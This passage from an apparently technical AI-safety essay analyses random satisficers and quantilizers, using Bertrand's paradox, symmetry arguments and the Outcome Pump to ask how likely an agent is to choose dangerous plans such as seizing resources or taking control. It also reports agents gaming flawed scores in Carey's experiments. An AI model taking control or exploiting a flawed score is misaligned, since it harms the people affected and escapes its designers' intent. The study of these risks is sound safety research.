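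The reader also anticipated the reply that reliable plans have more variants that still succeed. Under length weighting, extra variants don't add weight by themselves. Adding *m* free bits to the end of a plan gives 2<sup>*m*</sup> variants, but each is *m* bits longer, so together they weigh as much as the original plan.

Suppose a plan has ℓ bits and succeeds with probability *p*. Given that the drawn plan succeeds, its weight is proportional to *p* · 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. Adding a step that seizes resources lengthens the plan by *j* bits and can raise *p* to at most 1, so the longer plan can have more weight only if *j* is less than log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*). If the harmless plan works half the time, the step must add less than one bit. If it works one time in a million, the step can add just under 20 bits.

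The premise therefore matters only if harmless plans nearly always fail. That may be true of whole-brain emulation, but it is false of most ordinary tasks. A satisficer with a threshold gives reliability even less weight, because it treats all plans that reach the threshold alike.

A better argument for Bensinger's conclusion is based on the lengths of the descriptions. When a description can be a program, one short description of a successful plan is a program that searches for actions that achieve the goal and carries out the best ones. To be harmless, the program must also specify what to leave alone. Bensinger thinks that people make tolerable plans because of complicated machinery in the human brain, which designers of an AI would have to reproduce or replace. If that machinery takes 1,000 bits to describe, the search without it gets 2<sup>1,000</sup> times as much weight as the search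 with it.

However, a harmless plan doesn't have to spell out human values if it can refer to people who already have them. For example, an instruction to hire neuroscientists and pay them until they finish might be quite short. Whether that plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious goal depends on the goal. The post gives no lengths for either kind of plan.

### How large the gap would have to be

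The phrase "any extant formal language" turns the argument into a claim about many measures at once, and the invariance theorem gives a condition under which it would hold. Let the length of a whole set of plans be the number L for which 2<sup>−L</sup> is the set's total weight. Sixteen plans of 7 bits weigh 1/8, so as a set they have length 3. The odds of danger are then

m(D)/m(S) = 2<sup>L(S) − L(D)</sup>

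where S is the set of safe acceptable plans. In language A the difference L(S) − L(D) is 2 − 3 = −1, and in language B it is 4 − 1 = 3.

Suppose the two translators between a reference language and any other existing language total at most *c* bits. Changing the language can then reduce the difference in length between the safe and dangerous plans by at most *c* bits. A 99.9 per cent probability of danger requires odds of about 1,000 to 1, or 2<sup>10</sup>, which corresponds to a difference of 10 bits. So danger has at least that probability in every existing language if the dangerous plans are at least *c* + 10 bits shorter than the safe ones in the reference language.

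With 400 bits of translators, the required gap is 410 bits, or about 50 characters of ordinary text. With translators of 10,000 to 100,000 bits in each direction, the gap is about 2,500 to 25,000 characters, or roughly one to ten pages. A plan for inventing whole-brain emulation could well be much longer than that, so a gap of this size is possible. But the safe plans could instead be shorter than the dangerous ones by as much, in which case danger would be improbable in every existing language.

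The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A language uses the whole allowance only if it makes nearly all the dangerous plans as long as the translators permit and the safe ones as short as they permit. People developed existing languages without considering this distinction, so the argument probably needs a smaller gap. But no gap is large enough for every language someone could construct, because a rigged computer can give the safe plan any share of the total weight below 100%. Bensinger's claim would therefore be false without the word "extant".

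Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, commented that it was unclear which distribution Bensinger had in mind, and asked why length in existing formal languages should describe what training a neural network produces. This dispute about training does not affect the condition on lengths.

### Typing a program

Length weighting can also arise when nobody chooses a language. Suppose an agent in a world with a working computer picks each move at random from two options. A particular sequence of 30 moves takes the agent to the computer and makes it ready to accept a program, which the agent types in 0s and 1s. Running a given 200-bit program therefore takes 230 specific moves, which the agent makes with probability 2<sup>−230</sup>. Once the program is running, it can ignore the agent's later moves or lock the keyboard, so those moves can be anything.

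A draw that is uniform over sequences of moves therefore gives every program *p* a weight of at least 2<sup>−30</sup> · 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>. Apart from the factor of 2<sup>30</sup>, which is the same for all programs, this is at least the program's weight in the universal measure. The 30 moves act as a translator from raw moves to the computer's language.

This weakens the protection that random moves seemed to offer. If the computer can control machines that carry out a plan, a scheme of a million steps no longer has to appear move by move, with probability 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. It only needs a short program that generates the steps. Short programs can generate safe schemes too, so the odds can shift in either direction, but a dangerous plan is no longer improbable just because it has many moves.

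The same point underlies an argument that quantilizers are less cautious than they look. A random satisficer is a quantilizer, since it draws from the best fraction *q* of plans, where *q* is the share of the total measure that its acceptable plans make up. The argument compares a quantilizer that has *q* = 2<sup>−*n*</sup> with an optimizer that picks the best strategy it can express in *n* bits of output. Up to a constant number of extra bits, each does at least as well as the other.

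Suppose an optimizer picks the best strategy with a description of at most *n* bits, and the base distribution gives every such strategy a probability of at least 2<sup>−(*n*+*c*)</sup>, for some constant *c*. The strategies at least as good as the optimizer's then make up at least this fraction of the distribution, so a quantilizer that draws from the best 2<sup>−(*n*+*c*)</sup> of it always gets one of these.

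The other direction uses a pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output looks random but is always the same. The generator produces a numbered list of strategies that is a fair sample of the base distribution, so about one entry in 2<sup>*n*</sup> belongs to the best 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. For *n* = 20, this is about one in a million, and the chance that none of the first 10 · 2<sup>20</sup> entries qualifies is about e<sup>−10</sup>, or one in 22,000. Writing down the number of an entry in that range takes 24 bits. The optimizer can therefore output an instruction to run the generator and carry out a qualifying entry *m*, which takes 24 bits plus a fixed number for the instruction. It picks the best strategy available, so it does at least as well as entry *m*.

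The proof needs an encoding in which a program can specify a strategy by outputting it, and in which random strategies carry out an *n*-bit description with a probability of about 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. An agent that can reach a computer and type meets both conditions without a special encoding, if the computer can control what happens next. The argument also leaves out smaller terms, such as the few extra bits that a prefix-free code needs.

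The equivalence proof compares expected utilities and not harms, so it doesn't show that quantilizers fail as a safety measure, even though researchers had already found limiting an AI's output unsatisfactory. The optimizer always takes its single best strategy, while the quantilizer takes a typical one from a larger set, and the two sets may contain very different shares of dangerous plans. The size of *n* also depends on the base distribution. If random motor commands make coffee once in 2<sup>100</sup> attempts, a robot that quantilizes over them needs *n* to be about 100 to get any coffee, while one that quantilizes over a model of human operators may need only two bits.

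### Looking for a natural computer

Requiring short translators in both directions between a language and a trusted reference computer may not be enough to rule out rigged languages. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice from the language to the reference computer. Their examples also suggest that some bad languages would pass the test. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It weights every computable environment by the length of its description and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

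For any computable policy, there is a weighting that makes AIXI follow it. Half the weight goes to a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then gives it no further reward. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects a future reward above some small number ε, and because it never departs, it never learns that it is not in that world. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and the rest wrongly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

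The translators for this construction can be short. The bad computer can run the good one's programs with about log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) extra bits, or ten bits for ε = 1/1,000. In the other direction, the translator's length is the sum of the complexities of the reference computer, the policy and ε, plus a constant. A simple policy, such as doing nothing, adds very little to this length.

Müller tried to avoid a reference computer altogether, on the idea that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. The rigged computer in the example above emulates the ordinary one after a single bit, but the ordinary one needs a million bits to emulate the rigged one. Müller used this idea to define a random walk among all universal computers. Fixing the first bit of a computer's input to 0 or 1 gives two new computers, at least one of which is universal. The walk moves to a universal one, choosing by a coin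 toss if both are. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, that value would be the computer's natural weight. Averaging the universal measures with these weights would then give a measure that favoured no single computer.

Müller proved that the walk does not settle down. The proof uses an endless series of universal computers M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub> and so on. M<sub>*i*</sub> reads *i* bits, turns into a fixed universal computer if they are all 0, and otherwise turns into M<sub>*i*+1</sub>. A walk that starts at M<sub>1</sub> stays in the series forever with probability

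(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289

So with positive probability it never comes back, and the long-run share of every computer is therefore zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each member emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of computers. In one such set, a particular string in the input resets every computer to the same machine. But the result again depends on someone's choice of string and machine.

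Müller traces the failure to renaming. Applying the same computable permutation of the output strings to every computer leaves all the relations of emulation unchanged. So if the walk settles down on one set of computers, it also settles down on the renamed set, and nothing about emulation favours either set. On the set of all universal computers, every string would need the same probability as infinitely many others, which is the infinite fair lottery again.

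Renaming is an ordinary operation. In Müller's example, one person describes a box of gas by recording the positions of the particles before their velocities, and another does the reverse, so the same state of the gas has two different strings. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail. The later paper *Law without law* (2017) fixes an arbitrary universal computer. The argument is convincing for criteria based only on how computers emulate one another, but it does not exclude a criterion based on what the strings stand for, such as facts about the physical world or about the people who use the language.

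Renaming plans can swap the descriptions of a safe plan and a dangerous one. In language A, the safe plan has 2 bits and the 16 dangerous plans have 7 bits each. If the safe plan trades descriptions with one dangerous plan, the dangerous plans have a total weight of 1/4 + 15/128 = 47/128 and the safe plan has a weight of 1/128. The probability of danger rises from 1/3 to 47/48, or about 98 per cent, even though the two languages are equally easy to emulate.

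## Whether symmetry singles out a natural measure

The search for a natural language failed because renaming the plans produces a language as good as the original. Symmetry can also support a choice of measure. Turning a die onto another face doesn't change the problem of predicting its next roll, so a measure that favoured one face would treat identical problems differently. Only equal weights on the six faces stay the same under every turn. On this view, a measure is natural if it is unchanged by every transformation that leaves the problem unchanged.

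### Jaynes's argument for the chord

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, used this idea to defend a single answer to Bertrand's question. Jaynes agreed that intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely, and proposed applying indifference to problems rather than events. Two people with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities, so if a problem has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on anything the problem leaves out. Bertrand's question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, or the direction from which anyone looks at it. Jaynes pictured long straws falling on a floor and required the distribution of chords to stay the same when the circle turns, shrinks or moves.

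Because the circle can turn, the density of the chord's midpoint depends only on its distance from the centre. Let the radius be 1, and let F(*x*) be the probability that this distance is below *x*. Now draw a smaller circle of radius *a* with the same centre. A straw crosses it if the straw passes within *a* of the centre, and a fraction F(*ax*)/F(*a*) of these straws pass within *ax*. Someone who sees only the smaller circle faces the same problem on another scale, so this fraction has to equal F(*x*):

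F(*ax*) = F(*a*) F(*x*)

Only powers satisfy this equation, so F(*x*) = *x*<sup>*q*</sup> for some positive *q*, and the chord is longer than the side of the triangle with probability F(1/2) = 2<sup>−*q*</sup>. The radius method has *q* = 1, and the method that draws midpoints by area has *q* = 2. The endpoint method does not satisfy the equation, because F(1/2) = 1/3 would require F(1/4) to be 1/9, or about 0.11, and it is about 0.16.

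Moving the circle determines *q*. Suppose a straw passes at distance *r* from the centre, and θ is the angle between the direction of its midpoint and the direction in which the circle moves. If the circle moves by *b*, the straw's distance from the new centre is |*r* − *b* cos θ|. The density in *r* and θ is proportional to *r*<sup>*q*−1</sup>, and the same straws must be equally probable in both circles, so

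*r*<sup>*q*−1</sup> = |*r* − *b* cos θ|<sup>*q*−1</sup>

This holds for all straws only if *q* = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches wide. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted the predicted distribution.

Jaynes also explained why a symmetry in someone's knowledge should show up in real frequencies. A rain of straws with any other distribution would produce different results on circles in different places. A thrower who can't be sure of hitting the circle doesn't have the skill to produce those differences consistently. Jaynes acknowledged that a precise machine could produce any distribution.

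### The same symmetries, three answers

In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Alon Drory showed that rotation, scale and translation can also lead to Bertrand's other two answers. Jaynes's equation for moving the circle assumes that the straw stays in place and the midpoint of the chord changes. Suppose instead that the experimenter throws a dart, and a straw pinned to it turns until the dart marks the middle of a chord. When the circle moves, the dart stays in place and the chord changes. The density per unit of area must then be the same at the dart's old and new distances from the centre, so it is constant, which gives *q* = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

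To get 1/3, Drory balanced a pointed stick on the edge of the circle and let it fall. A stick that falls across the circle marks a chord. The circle can now move only in ways that keep the foot of the stick on its edge, which amounts to turning the circle around that point, so the direction of the fall must be uniform. In 700 trials the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of these chords, or 33.9 per cent, were longer than the side of the triangle.

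| How the experimenter selects a chord | What stays in place when the circle moves | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a long straw | The line along the straw | 1/2 |
| Throwing a dart that marks the midpoint | The midpoint | 1/4 |
| Dropping a stick from the edge | The foot of the stick | 1/3 |

Scale symmetry also takes a different form for a stick dropped from the circle's edge. Jaynes compared two circles with the same centre, but a stick dropped this way can mark chords in two circles only if they touch at its foot. Drory concludes that the straw experiment was not an independent test of Jaynes's reasoning, because his equations already described throwing straws. Once someone has chosen a procedure, the symmetries still give the distribution it produces, even when it is unclear which coordinate to treat as uniform.

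### Haar measure

A group of transformations is a set in which one can undo any transformation, or carry out one after another, and the result is again in the set. The rotations of a circle form a group. A measure m is invariant under a group if, for every transformation *g* and every set B of options,

m(*g*B) = m(B)

If there are finitely many options and the group can carry any of them to any other, an invariant measure must give them all equal weight. By a theorem that goes back to Alfréd Haar in 1933, a continuous group that meets a mild technical condition has an invariant measure on its own elements, now called Haar measure, which is unique up to a constant factor. If such a group can carry any option to any other, the options also have at most one invariant measure, up to a constant factor, that gives bounded sets a finite size.

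| Options | Transformations | Invariant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a circle | Rotations | Arc length |
| Moments in time | Shifts | Duration |
| Positive amounts | Multiplying by a constant | Difference in the logarithm |
| Straight lines in a plane | Slides and rotations | Distance times angle |
| Pairs of points on a circle | Rotating each point separately | Product of the arc lengths |

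Sassoli de Bianchi uses the last two rows to explain Bertrand's answers. Chords chosen as lines give 1/2, and chords chosen as pairs of points give 1/3. Chords chosen by their midpoints give 1/4, because area is the invariant measure for points in the plane under slides and rotations. The theorem guarantees one measure for each group, and people who disagree about the chord are using different groups.

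A group can also be too small or too large to single out a measure. Rotating the circle never changes the length of a chord, so invariance under rotation alone does not determine how probable longer chords are. A group that includes both shifts and stretches of a line has no invariant measure, because the shifts force the measure to be length, and stretching changes lengths.

Some invariant measures, such as duration over all of time, have an infinite total, so a uniform draw needs limits that the symmetry doesn't provide.

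### Shackel's objections

Shackel distinguished two strategies for defending the principle of indifference against Bertrand's paradox. One is to divide the question into several, as Marinoff did, and the other is to show that it has a single answer, as Jaynes tried to do.

To support the objection to dividing Bertrand's question, Shackel compares it to asking the way to a riverbank that several paths reach, which is a single question even if it has several answers. Asking how much Fred weighs is different, because there is no such thing as a Fred in general and the question has no answer until somebody says which Fred.

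Shackel objects that Jaynes's argument assumes that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses the chord along the same line in every other circle that the line crosses. This is true of straws, but Bertrand asked only about a chord in a circle, not about lines that extend beyond it, so Jaynes solved a narrower problem.

*Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (Shackel 2024) examines unpublished manuscripts in which the philosopher Franz Brentano tried to correct Bertrand using rotation alone, and defended the answer 1/4. When the radius turns, the midpoints of the shorter chords travel on average three times as far as those of the longer ones. Brentano therefore multiplied the radius method's 1:1 odds of a longer chord by 1:3, which gives a probability of 1/4. Shackel points out that the same correction changes the endpoint method's odds from 1:2 to 1:6, which gives a probability of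 1/7.

Someone who doesn't know which method produced the chord might average over all possible measures on chords. Shackel calls this meta-indifference and argues that it leads to a regress. Averaging over measures requires a measure on the set of measures, and there is no natural measure on that set either. Different choices give different averages, and averaging over those choices would require yet another measure.

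Shackel's 2024 article calls the principle of indifference a necessary truth, because events that we have no reason to tell apart cannot sensibly have different epistemic probabilities. But the principle also implies that 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 are equal, which is why the result is a paradox. Shackel's book from the same year, which includes a chapter titled "Symmetry: The Forlorn Hope", proposes that a more general principle about knowledge limits where indifference applies.

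### The universal average

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, tried to average over measures. They separated the easy problem of specifying what someone throws from the hard problem of specifying what "at random" means once that is clear. A person might throw a stick, or two pebbles that mark the ends of the chord. Either can be thrown in many ways, each with its own probability density. Their universal average is taken over all of these densities.

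To define it, they divided the range of a coordinate into *n* equal cells, gave equal weight to each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 densities that are constant on some of the cells and zero on the rest, and let *n* grow without limit. With two cells, the three densities put all the probability on the left cell, all on the right cell, or half on each, so the left cell's average probability is (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. The average is uniform for every *n*, so the stick gives 1/2, two pebbles give 1/3, and a pebble that marks the midpoint gives 1/4.

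Shackel objected in the 2024 book that the equal cells, the two permitted values and the equal weights were all unjustified, and that the limit added nothing. The choice of average does affect the result. Aerts once averaged over draws uniform within a random interval, choosing the interval's centre and half-width uniformly from all the pairs that fit. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, shows that this average favours the middle of the range. Applied to the position of a thrown stick, it would make the probability of a longer chord about 0.65.

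The reply of October 2026 answers with the theorem that any random selection of densities that treats equal cells alike has a uniform average. Sassoli de Bianchi calls such selections indifferent and proves the theorem by symmetry. Swapping two cells changes nothing, so all *n* cells have the same average probability. These averages add up to 1, so each is 1/*n*. The proof works for any number of permitted values, and it explains why the limit added nothing. Aerts's random intervals are not indifferent, because the middle cells belong to more of them than the outer cells do.

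Many measures on the set of measures are indifferent, but they all have the same average, so we don't have to choose among them. The theorem therefore resolves the regress, but only if we already have a measure of length.

In *Are quantum measurements universal?*, Sassoli de Bianchi proves that an indifferent selection always picks the uniform density unless it sometimes picks a measure that gives a single point positive probability. This exception matters to a designer who selects a measure at random for several agents to share. Suppose the dangerous plans form an interval. Let *p* be the average probability of choosing a dangerous plan, and let β be the chance that two draws from the selected measure land on exactly the same plan. Two agents who share the measure then both do harm with probability *p*² + β*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, this is 5.5 per cent, compared with 1 per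 cent if the agents draw independently from the uniform measure.

Length itself can't be derived from indifference, because no probability measure is unchanged by both rearranging and stretching. Sassoli de Bianchi gives a short proof. Cutting the range into pieces, stretching or shrinking them and putting them back in another order can carry any interval shorter than the whole range to any other, so all such intervals would have the same probability *c*. If one of them is cut in two, each half also has probability *c*, so *c* = 2*c* and *c* = 0. But a few such intervals cover the entire range, so its total probability would be 0 instead of 1.

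In reply, Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that the average depends on the coordinate and repairs a flaw that Shackel found in the 2014 proof that two-valued densities can approximate any other. Sassoli de Bianchi also treats it as a matter of taste whether the paradox is solved or the question is incomplete. Shackel had conceded in 2007 that the search for a single answer may be impossible to refute conclusively, that Jaynes's symmetries suit the straws, and that some other form of meta-indifference might escape the objections. They still disagree about whether naming the thrown object answers Bertrand's question or replaces it with a different one. On either position, a random satisficer has no measure until someone supplies a notion of size for plans.

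### Three symmetries of a plan space

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by ordering any whole number of units of some supply, from 1 to 999,999. It types the order as six digits. Orders below 100,000 harm nobody. Orders from 100,000 to 399,999 cause a serious shortage in town A, those from 400,000 to 699,999 in town B, and larger ones in town C. The utility function doesn't depend on shortages, so every order is acceptable and has the same utility. Which transformations leave the agent's problem the same?

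One candidate symmetry is permuting the labels of the actions. Jaynes points out that a question about poker hands doesn't specify the deck's order before the shuffle, so the answer must stay the same under all 52! permutations of the cards. If we may likewise permute the ten digits at each of the six positions, we can turn any string into any other, so all strings have equal weight and the probability of danger is 900,000/999,999, or about 90 per cent.

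The card argument works because ordinary shufflers can't control where a card ends up. An agent that reads its keypad has this control, and it knows that swapping 0 and 9 in the first position turns an order for 50 units into one for 900,050. The symmetry holds for an agent that types blindly and checks afterwards whether the order is acceptable, but even then the probabilities depend on the keypad. If the agent instead enters one digit from 1 to 9 and then a number of zeros from 0 to 5, nine of the 54 possible orders are for 100,000 units or more. Symmetry under permutations of these labels then gives a probability of danger of 1/6.

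Another candidate is permuting the four outcomes, which are no shortage and a shortage in A, B or C. They have the same utility, so swapping them does not change any expected utility, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem uses swaps of this kind. The only measure invariant under all such swaps gives each outcome probability 1/4, so the probability of danger is 75 per cent. But no permutation of the orders can produce these swaps, since 99,999 orders lead to no shortage and 300,000 lead to a shortage in A.

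The remaining candidate is a change of units. Suppose one engineer records the order in kilograms and another in grams, and each knows only that it is some positive number. Their knowledge is the same, so they should use the same density *f*. If *a* is the conversion factor, the rule for changing variables requires

*f*(*x*) = *a f*(*ax*)

Setting *x* = 1 gives *f*(*a*) = *f*(1)/*a*, so the density is proportional to 1/*x*, as it is when the logarithm of *x* is drawn uniformly. If each whole-number order *x* has weight 1/*x*, the probability of danger is 16 per cent.

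Once the engineers know the limits, they no longer have the same knowledge, because one has a range that ends at 999,999 and the other a range that ends at 999,999,000. The only remaining requirement is that converting units must not change the odds. Every density proportional to a power of *x* satisfies it, because the conversion factor cancels. Scale invariance left Jaynes with a similar family of powers, and he needed a further symmetry to choose among them. If adding a fixed amount to every order also leaves the problem the same, the density must be constant, and the probability of danger is again 90 per cent.

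| Transformation that supposedly changes nothing | What it makes equally likely | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Permuting the digits at each position | Every six-digit order | 90% |
| Permuting the labels on the keypad with zeros | Each of its 54 orders | 17% |
| Permuting the outcomes | No shortage, or a shortage in A, B or C | 75% |
| Changing the units, with no known limits | Ranges with the same ratio of largest to smallest | 16% |

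No measure has all these symmetries. Symmetry under permutations of the six digits gives orders for 1 unit and for 900,000 units equal weight, while symmetry under changes of units gives the smaller order 900,000 times the weight of the larger. Jaynes suspected a similar conflict in the problem of how probable it is that a mixture is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. That problem leaves so much unspecified that its symmetry group may be too large to allow any answer, and Jaynes called such problems overdetermined.

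### Symmetries that respect harm

A designer who cares about the towns would not agree that the problem stays the same when a transformation turns an order for 50 units into one for 900,050. But if we admit only transformations that carry safe plans to safe plans and dangerous plans to dangerous plans, symmetry can never determine the odds of danger. If we start with any invariant measure and multiply the weight of every dangerous plan by the same positive number *t*, the new measure is still invariant, because no transformation moves weight between the two kinds of plan, and the odds of danger are *t* times as large.

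A symmetry can therefore determine the odds only if it maps some safe plan to a dangerous one, or the reverse. One could defend such a symmetry by arguing that the decision problem is the agent's, and the agent's utility function doesn't count the harm. But the agent's problem also includes the consequences of its actions, and this structure may rule out the symmetry.

In the ten-move game, all 512 sequences that begin with a right succeed by ordinary delivery, while only 16 of those that begin with a left succeed, by taking control. Suppose we may swap left and right at any point in the game, depending on the moves made so far, as long as every success remains a success. We can't swap the first move, because that would send 512 successes to a half of the game that has only 16. We can swap any of the nine moves after an initial right, or any of the last four after six lefts. A measure that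 these swaps leave unchanged must give every ordinary sequence the same weight *a* and every control sequence the same weight *b*. The odds of danger are then 16*b*/(512*a*), or *b*/(32*a*), and the symmetries of the game allow any ratio of *b* to *a*. To determine the ratio, we have to specify how often the agent plays a particular control sequence relative to a particular ordinary one.

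## Taking the measure from a real process

A real process that produces sequences of moves determines the ratio that the symmetries of the ten-move game leave open. If a human dispatcher makes an ordinary delivery 990,000 times in a million and takes over the network once, the odds of danger are 1 to 990,000, and nobody has to choose which options to treat as equally likely. A designer could use the frequencies of such a process as the measure. Two candidates are physics, which gives every course of events a probability, and human behaviour.

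### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its user asks for heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads, because any flip that came up tails would have caused a reset. The Outcome Pump is in effect a random satisficer that uses physical probability as its measure and redraws until it finds an acceptable plan.

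The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If an outcome *x* has physical probability *p*(*x*) and reset probability *r*(*x*), the probability of ending up with *x* is proportional to the weight *p*(*x*)(1 − *r*(*x*)). If a fair coin has a reset probability of 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, the weights are 0.005 for heads and 0.495 for tails, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

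In the essay, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother trapped inside. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user holds up her photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user then imagines forbidding explosions, and in that case she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

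The odds of an explosion depend on how likely it is compared with the other ways out. Suppose that firefighters would bring her out with probability 1 in 1,000 and that the gas main would throw her out with probability 1 in 100,000. If the user asks only for her to be outside, the odds of an explosion are 1 to 100. If the fire brigade is so far away that its chance falls to 1 in 10 million, the odds become 100 to 1, although the gas main is no more dangerous than before. Rewarding distance also raises the odds. If the firefighters carry her 20 metres, the explosion throws her 100 metres, and the device is 1,000 times as likely to keep an outcome at 100 metres as one at 20, the original odds of 1 to 100 become 10 to 1.

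If the user presses the device's Regret Button, the device almost always resets that future. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can reach the button. Suppose the user survives 99 per cent of explosions and always presses the button afterwards. The button then divides the odds of an explosion by about 100, but the user dies in nearly all the explosions that remain.

No designer chose the physical probabilities, so they are arguably a more natural measure than one based on a list or a coordinate. But harming someone does not make an event physically less probable. Yudkowsky points out that a human rescuer wouldn't think of blowing up the building, and that the wish sounds safe because people don't consider the plans they would find appalling. He concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. Drawing options from human behaviour is an attempt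 to use people's judgement without writing it down.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a base distribution γ over actions and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. It goes through the actions from highest to lowest expected utility, adding up their probabilities under γ until the total is *q* and counting only as much of the last action's probability as fits. It then draws one of these actions in proportion to the probability counted for each.

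Suppose γ gives four actions, from best to worst, probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and *q* is 0.2. The quantilizer keeps all of the best action's 0.1 probability and 0.1 of the second action's 0.3, so it chooses each with probability 1/2. With *q* = 1 it samples from γ itself, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the best action to which γ gives any probability.

Let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses action *a*. The quantilizer divides the probabilities it keeps by *q* and never adds any, so for every action

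Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does and the utility function misses. The designer doesn't know *c*, except that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

sum of Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the agent drew directly from γ. Drawing from the top 10 per cent of actions gives at most ten times the expected harm of imitation, and drawing from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times. If *c* is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for the rest, the probability that the quantilizer does harm is at most γ(harmful actions)/*q*.

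Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility. Suppose a rule R has an expected cost at most 1/*q* times that of γ for every possible cost function. A cost function that is 1/γ(*a*) for one action *a* and 0 for all others has expected cost 1 under γ and R(*a*)/γ(*a*) under R, so R(*a*) can't exceed γ(*a*)/*q*. If γ(*a*) is 0, R(*a*) must also be 0, since a cost on *a* alone has expected cost 0 under γ. The guarantee therefore limits each action's probability to at most γ(*a*)/*q*. Under these limits, expected utility is highest when the best action gets as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the total is 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

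In the ten-move game, let γ be uniform over the 1,024 sequences. The 528 acceptable sequences have total probability 33/64 and the 16 control sequences have total probability 1/64. A random satisficer is a quantilizer with *q* = 33/64, so its probability of taking control is at most (1/64)/(33/64) = 1/33. The exact probability is also 1/33 (16/528), because the bound is exact whenever all the harmful actions are above the cut-off.

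### A bound for every base distribution

The proof of the bound assumes nothing about γ. If γ is instead uniform over the game's 18 outcomes, counting failure as one, control has probability 16/18 and *q* is 17/18, so the bound is 16/17, or 94 per cent. The theorem therefore covers both an agent that takes control 3 per cent of the time and one that does so 94 per cent of the time. The theorem limits how much selecting for utility can increase the danger, but the danger before selection depends entirely on the base distribution.

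A random satisficer's *q* also shrinks as the job gets harder. In the harder version, where only 20 sequences succeed and 16 of those take control, the bound rises to 80 per cent. A designer could keep the earlier bound by leaving *q* at 33/64, but success would no longer be guaranteed, because the quantilizer would choose among the 20 sequences that succeed and 508 that fail. It would still take control 3 per cent of the time, but it would make an ordinary delivery less than 1 per cent of the time.

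Stuart Armstrong has described cases in which a quantilizer fails because the fraction is wrong. Suppose that, under γ, 90 per cent of actions are mediocre, 9 per cent are good, and 1 per cent score highest but are disastrous.

| Fraction *q* | Mediocre | Good | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The quantilizer does little better than γ with a large fraction, and always causes a disaster with a very small one. No value in the table gives mostly good actions at a low risk. In another of Armstrong's cases, every high-scoring action is harmful, so quantilizing can't help, and Armstrong blames the choice of utility function. Armstrong also considered drawing from all actions whose score is within some percentage of the best, which avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to leave only disastrous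 ones.

Armstrong suggests making sure that a safe way to score highly exists. For example, a designer could cap the utility at one paperclip and leave the agent some simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. Armstrong reasons that if one safe policy exists, there are probably many similar ones. But having many similar policies doesn't help under every measure, since free bits add no weight to a plan under length weighting.

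### Hidden benefits

The bound limits hidden harms but doesn't preserve hidden benefits. Suppose half of the actions in γ have an unnoticed side effect worth +100 and the other half have one worth −100, so the side effects average to zero under γ. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/2 could keep only the harmful half and lose 100 every time. This doesn't violate the bound, because the expected harm under γ, counting only the losses, is 50.

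*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer gives the best worst-case guarantee. It does so if there is an upper limit to how much better an action can be than its score. If there is only a lower limit, either imitation or plain optimization gives a better guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation gives any guarantee.

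Carey also tested quantilizers on three control tasks with a flawed score, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. There were 901 recordings for a car that has to climb a hill, 3,835 for a hopping robot and 380 for a pinball game. In all three, a reinforcement learning agent trained on the flawed score exploited it. The hopper's score rewarded leaning forward, so the agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did the intended task better than these agents every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

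The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, but quantilizing worked best elsewhere. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best recordings, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over optimizing a bad score, but not clearly over imitation.

### Human behaviour as the base distribution

MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to perform it. A system told to reduce cancer rates would then be unlikely to do so by giving people another fatal disease first, even if its utility function scored that plan highly. If people rarely hand their tasks to maximizers, the system would also be unlikely to do so, which answers the objection that satisficers tend to become maximizers.

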